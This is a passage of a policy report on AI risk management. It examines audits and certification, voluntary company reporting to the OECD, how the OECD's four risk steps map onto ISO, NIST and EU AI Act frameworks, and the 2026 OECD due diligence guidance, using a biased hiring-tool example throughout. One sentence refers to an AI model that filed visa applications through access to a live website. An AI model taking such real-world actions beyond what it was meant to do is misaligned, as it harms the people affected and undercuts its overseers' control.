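| Audit | Whether the evidence supported a particular claim on a particular date | Whether the tool has changed since |
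| Standard | What a group of experts agreed to require or recommend | Whether the employer does it |
| Certification | That a certifier found that an organisation or product met a standard | Anything the standard does not cover |

An auditor with access to the raw data could recalculate the ratio of 0.90 and check that the employer had not dropped some applicants from the count. An auditor who saw only policies and minutes could confirm that the employer has a procedure for measuring the ratio, but not that the ratio is right. Even a thorough audit goes out of date. An audit done the month after retraining would correctly find a ratio of 0.90, but the employer could still be showing it to applicants after the ratio had fallen to 0.78.

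Organisations can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers the management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and checks. An employer could hold a valid certificate while its tool had a ratio of 0.78, provided it was noticing such problems and dealing with them. The certificate would be evidence of competent management, but an applicant could easily misread it as proof that the tool was fair.

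The OECD suggests periodic "internal or third-party reviews or audits", so a company can follow its advice without using an outside auditor. Internal auditors know the system better and can check it more often, but they work for the organisation whose claims they are checking. An outside audit with access to the data seems proportionate for a tool that decides who gets an interview for thousands of jobs, and the 50 employers could share the cost.

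### What companies say they do

The best recent evidence of how companies carry out these steps is their own reports. At the request of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, the OECD built a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and launched a simpler version of the framework, HAIP 2.0, in late May 2026. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) introduces the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, transparency and incident management. Several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they describe it.

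The detailed findings published so far are about AI agents. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, for uses such as customer service, legal research and healthcare. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how their risk management covers agents across the lifecycle. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can access and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise, so small firms can do this too.

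The figure of eight is the most worrying because a company that tests only the model could miss the kind of risk behind the visa applications. Anthropic's model was able to file those only because it had access to a live website. Still, the other 18 organisations may do more than they reported, and the eight may do less.

Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. A company with weak risk management can choose not to submit a report, so these practices are probably less common among all AI companies than among the 31. The rise from 25 reports to 31 also does not show that practice has improved, because the form changed and the OECD set out to attract a broader range of organisations.

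Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Goldman (2026), an executive at the software company Salesforce, makes this case in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Salesforce was one of the first companies to contribute to the framework and says it also contributed to the second version. The prospect of an advantage may persuade more companies to report, but it also gives them a reason to describe their practices favourably.

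Even an honest answer may reveal little about results. The employer in the example could truthfully tick a box saying it monitors its hiring tool for bias both when the ratio was 0.90 and when it was 0.78. To tell the difference, a reader would need the ratio, the number of applicants it was based on and the date of the test.

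## How the four steps match other frameworks, and what the OECD built on them

An employer that uses a hiring tool in several countries has to consider other rules and standards besides the OECD's four steps. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite datasets of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and describe firms that are unsure which to follow. They recommend regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. The OECD hoped the four steps would help with this, and calls them an "interoperability framework" when they are used as a common basis for comparing other frameworks.

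### Four other frameworks

ISO 31000 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization for managing any kind of risk. It contains principles, advice on fitting risk management into an organisation, and a process. In the OECD's summary of the process, an organisation consults people, establishes the context, and then assesses, treats, monitors and records its risks. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps the same structure.

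NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions. "Govern" covers culture, policies and roles, "map" covers context and the risks that come with it, "measure" covers analysing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers setting priorities and acting on them.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act legally requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk, so this requirement will apply to the hiring tool's vendor if it sells the tool in the EU. The EU has postponed the start date for such tools to 2 December 2027.

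The OECD's own due diligence process comes from its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and has six steps. A company embeds responsible conduct in its policies; identifies and assesses harm; stops, prevents or mitigates it; tracks the results; communicates what it has done; and helps remedy harm it caused or contributed to.

The table draws on provisions that the OECD and NIST have paired with one another:

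| OECD step | ISO 31000 | NIST | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Scope, context and criteria | Map | Intended purpose, checked against lists of high-risk uses | Step 2: first scoping of risks |
| Assess | Risk assessment | Measure and much of map | Identifying and evaluating known and foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Step 2: in-depth assessment |
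| Treat | Risk treatment | Manage | Risk-management measures and testing (Article 9) | Step 3: cease, prevent, mitigate |
| Govern | Leadership, consultation, monitoring, recording | Govern, with parts of measure and manage | Quality management, documentation, monitoring after sale | Steps 1, 4 and 5: embed, track, communicate |
| No matching step | None listed | None listed | None listed | Step 6: remediation |

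### Where the matches are loose

The OECD pairs "define" with NIST's "map" in the glossary of its 2026 due diligence guidance. But NIST's crosswalk, a document that matches its functions to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, also puts identifying risks and analysing their likelihood under "map", while the OECD puts that work under "assess". A team that marked "map" as complete after only defining its system would have skipped much of what NIST expects.

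"Measure" is harder still to place. The OECD's glossary pairs it with "assess", but the guidance's table of provisions for identifying and assessing harm lists parts of "govern" and "map" and none of "measure". Two parts of "measure" appear under tracking. Measure 2, which covers testing a system for qualities such as safety and fairness, appears in none of the six tables. The employer's test of shortlisting rates is clearly assessment, but a reader who relied on the tables would not find Measure 2, its closest NIST counterpart.

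The main difficulty with the EU Act is working out who is responsible for managing risk. Article 9 applies to the vendor, while the employer has other, lighter duties as a user. This is easy to get wrong because the OECD and the Act use "deploy" differently. In the OECD's usage, the vendor deploys a system by making it available. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, in this case the employer. A contract that leaves risk management to "the deployer" could therefore give the job to either company, depending on which definition the reader uses.

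The frameworks also define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 and NIST include good effects as well as bad ones, so the employer could record faster hiring as an opportunity and a discrimination lawsuit as a threat. The EU Act and the OECD's due diligence guidance define risk in terms of harm. Under the OECD's definition, the first entry would be the interviews that applicants in group B did not get. Two competent teams using different frameworks could therefore list different risks under the same heading.

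### The "Common guideposts" study

The OECD examined such similarities and differences in a follow-up to the 2023 report. According to its *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* page, the OECD planned to map frameworks and standards to the four steps, then compare their concepts and terms in more detail. It planned to include work by ISO, NIST, the engineering association IEEE, the EU and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself.

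The resulting paper, the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023), concluded that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process. According to the OECD's *Steering AI's Future* (2025), the frameworks differ in the order of the work, the intended audience, the range of risks and the terminology, but generally aim at the same outcomes. Most of the differences concern the "govern" step, as Caira had reported in July 2023.

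The OECD drew the four steps from ISO 31000, the NIST framework and its own due diligence guidance, so we should expect the steps to match those three. A good match with the EU Act or the IEEE standard is better evidence of independent agreement, although their drafters may have learned from ISO 31000 too.

The finding that the frameworks differ mainly on "govern" is more informative, and it is awkward for a report about accountability. A plausible reason is that governance depends on who is in charge and whom they answer to, which the frameworks have little reason to agree on. The other steps are common to almost any method of managing risk, since they involve describing a system, looking for harm and doing something about it. ISO 31000 makes monitoring a separate part of the process, while NIST spreads it over broader functions. Due diligence has separate steps for policies, tracking and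 communication, and the EU Act brings in regulators.

### Does complying with one framework satisfy another?

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that complying with one of the NIST framework, the EU Act or ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, does not establish compliance with another, even when their processes are similar. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work, the Act covers particular systems and the companies that sell or use them, and NIST's framework covers the activity of managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat this voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the law.

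The hiring tool's vendor could hold a certificate and still break the Act, for instance if the tool's training data did not meet the legal requirements.

Even two voluntary frameworks do not match one to one. NIST has also mapped its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In that mapping, the NIST item on monitoring and periodically reviewing the risk-management process corresponds to three clauses, on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. An organisation could do all three on schedule without reviewing whether the process itself works well.

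Applying the frameworks to the same tool can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose the vendor improves the tool until its ratio is 0.98 and every other test looks good. A contextual assessment in NIST's style might find a low remaining risk, but the tool would still be legally high-risk because it is used in recruitment. Dhiman recommends recording each conclusion separately, so that nobody takes a good test result as a reason to ignore a legal duty.

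Evidence can carry over from one framework to another. Dhiman proposes a single register of controls, with each control linked to the provisions it serves and the documents that support it. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the certifier, the bank's own managers and the regulator could all use one set of model documents, bias tests, decision logs and impact assessments. This seems sensible, since the bank would otherwise run the same test three times. But the scheme is conceptual, and Dhiman has not measured how much work it saves a real organisation.

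Dhiman agrees with the OECD about much of the overlap. All three instruments in the comparison involve work across the lifecycle, risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. Dhiman disagrees with people who think this overlap lets them substitute one framework for another. The OECD does not treat the frameworks as interchangeable either, and warns that its tables of provisions are "not an equivalency framework".

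Complying with a framework can count towards meeting a law's requirements when lawmakers or regulators decide that it does. Under Article 40 of the EU Act, a provider that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties partly because these standards were slow to arrive. Colorado's original AI law accepted two voluntary frameworks, NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

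Markets can also give companies a practical reason to adopt a single standard. According to the OECD, gold exchanges and trade bodies in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India all require traders to show that they follow OECD standards on responsible business. The OECD thinks AI governance could converge too, but a company can sell AI in many places without going through anything like a gold exchange. The nearest equivalents may be what the OECD calls control points, such as chip manufacturers and developers of foundation models, which do business with many other companies.

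### How much of the work plan the OECD delivered

"Common guideposts" was only the start of a programme. The expert group had five tasks, and Caira presented the same five as goals in July 2023. The results are uneven:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Map frameworks to the four steps | Delivered in "Common guideposts", with more detailed tables for the six due diligence steps in 2026 |
| Compare concepts and terms, and analyse gaps | Mostly delivered: the 2026 glossary compares terms, but the OECD describes the gaps only briefly |
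| Turn the analysis into due diligence practice | Delivered as guidance in February 2026 |
| Analyse how certification schemes align with OECD standards | No ratings of schemes in the 2026 guidance |
| Build an interactive tool for comparing frameworks | Still planned when the guidance came out; launch unconfirmed |

The missing work on certification matters to the employer, which wants to know whether a vendor's certificate covers what the OECD expects. The 2026 tables show which clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 relate to each step, but they don't show whether a certifier checks those clauses thoroughly.

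The online tool is the hardest item to identify because descriptions of it differ. The OECD refers readers of the guidance to modules in its online catalogue of AI tools. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* mentions future online models that will apply the guidance to specific risks and types of user. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, wrote that the OECD planned a navigation tool for later in 2026 that would link the guidance to national rules. Only this navigation tool resembles the one in the work plan. The models OECD Watch mentions could help an employer assess a hiring tool, but they would not necessarily let the employer compare the EU Act with NIST's framework.

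### The 2026 guidance

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is the most substantial result of the programme. The OECD organised it around the six due diligence steps, so the four steps are now mainly a way of comparing terms. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to rely on it as a blueprint for complying with the law.

It divides companies into three groups by activity, an idea the OECD traces to the 2023 report:

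- Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, code, computing power and money.
- Group 2 designs, develops, deploys and operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own business, whatever its sector.

In the hiring example, a cloud provider would be in Group 1, the vendor in Group 2 and the 50 employers in Group 3. A company can belong to more than one group. An employer that retrained the tool on its own records, for example, would probably take on Group 2 duties as well. Most of the practical examples in the guidance are for Group 2, so employers have fewer to follow than the vendor does.

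The groups matter because due diligence extends to a company's business relationships. How much a company should do depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only directly linked to it through a product, service or supplier. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company sells a worker-monitoring system to a buyer with a record of unlawful union busting, and the buyer uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed a risky product without enough safeguards and sold it to a risky customer. In another scenario, a university gets the same system for a study but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The seller does not contribute to that harm because nothing about the customer or its stated purpose made the misuse likely.

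A company that is directly linked to a harm can come to contribute to it. The OECD gives the example of a company that buys labelled medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. If the buyer keeps ordering images and does nothing about the harm, it may eventually be contributing to it. The OECD expects the buyer to use its leverage first, for instance by writing conditions into contracts or offering longer contracts in return for improvements, and to end the relationship only as a last resort.

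Each of the six steps begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, including guidelines from Japan, Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The vendor can use these tables as an index. For example, if it already has a risk-treatment plan under ISO/IEC 42001, it can look up step 3 to find the related parts of the EU Act and the NIST framework.

### Stakeholders and remedies

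The OECD believes its approach closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remediation. To be meaningful, engagement should be two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views. The OECD suggests involving people from the first discussions of a product's purpose through to testing after deployment. In its example, a healthcare developer consults doctors and patients and learns that they care more about understanding the output than about a small gain in accuracy. If the developer learned this only after training its model, it would have to start again or disappoint them.

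The OECD concedes that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people about each one at several stages. It suggests that such companies consult at a higher level and apply the lessons to individual products, keeping product-specific consultation for high-risk uses if necessary. A recruitment tool would be a strong candidate for its own consultation.

NIST's crosswalk gives some support to the claim of a gap, since it lists no match in the NIST framework for ISO/IEC 23894's process clause on communication and consultation. But the gap is smaller than this suggests, because NIST matches a related clause, on establishing communication and consultation, to its "govern" function, which also includes engagement with people outside the organisation. A crosswalk is weak evidence that a framework neglects a subject or that two frameworks are equivalent.

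The OECD has a better case on remediation. Its table for step 1, on policies and management systems, has entries from 18 frameworks. The table for step 6, on remediation, has entries from seven, which don't include the ISO standards, the NIST framework or the EU AI Act. Some of these are only loosely related to remediation, such as an article on terms and conditions in the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act does let people in the EU complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but neither right restores what they lost.

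Remediation aims to restore people to the position they would have been in without the harm. The OECD lists five kinds of remedy: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees that the harm will not recur. For the hiring tool, restitution is difficult because nobody can say for certain which rejected applicants a fair tool would have shortlisted. But the employer could run the retrained tool on the original 10,000 applications. If it shortlisted 27% of group B, it would pick 1,080 people instead of 840, so at least 240 of them would be people it had rejected before. The employer could offer them interviews for the next suitable vacancies. Some will have found other jobs, but the employer would still owe them an acknowledgement of what happened.

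Due diligence also comes with a complaints process. Governments that follow the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run National Contact Points, and any person or organisation can bring a case to one about a company's conduct. The contact point offers mediation or a similar procedure, must publish a final statement, and can make recommendations. It is not a court and cannot order the employer to pay anyone. An applicant could still use it to press for a public answer, which the accountability principle in the OECD AI Principles does not provide for.

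### Reactions from civil society and business

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that had lobbied for stronger text, called the guidance useful but disappointing. It mainly objected that the OECD did not list AI's many possible harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or give detailed examples. The OECD explains that it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", meaning it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date.

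The OECD's reason justifies not publishing a list of harms that claims to be complete. Companies might stop looking once they reached the end of it, and it would miss any harms that appeared the following year. This is a weaker reason for having no list at all. Discrimination in hiring will not stop being a risk soon, and small companies without human rights specialists are the most likely to overlook a harm that nobody names. The guidance does list high-risk uses, including CV-sorting software, and gives scattered examples of harm. A dated online list of harms, which the OECD could revise without reopening the guidance, would address most of its concern, and the promised use-case models could include one.

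OECD Watch also objects that the guidance fails to call attention to governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. This seems only partly fair, because the OECD mentions police and intelligence agencies as users whose identity affects the risk, and advises companies not to contribute to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest. But these remarks are brief and easy to miss. OECD Watch is more convincing when it complains that the OECD implies gaps in other standards without spelling them out. The remediation table leaves out the frameworks with nothing to list, so readers have to compare it with the earlier tables to notice which ones are missing.

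The OECD's case to businesses is largely commercial. It argues that trustworthy companies find it easier to raise money and win customers, who increasingly ask about AI risk when they buy. It also argues that early work on risk can spare a company the cost of adapting its systems for each new market. AI CERTs adds that companies can map their controls once and reuse the evidence across jurisdictions. These expectations are reasonable, but AI CERTs sells certifications, and companies still have to check reused evidence against each law.

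Small firms will find the costs hardest to bear, but the OECD expects them to carry out due diligence too. It encourages them to share the work through industry initiatives, within the limits of competition law, and encourages larger companies to support their smaller partners. If the hiring tool's vendor were a start-up with ten staff that could not afford to consult applicants on its own, its 50 customers could pay for the consultation together.
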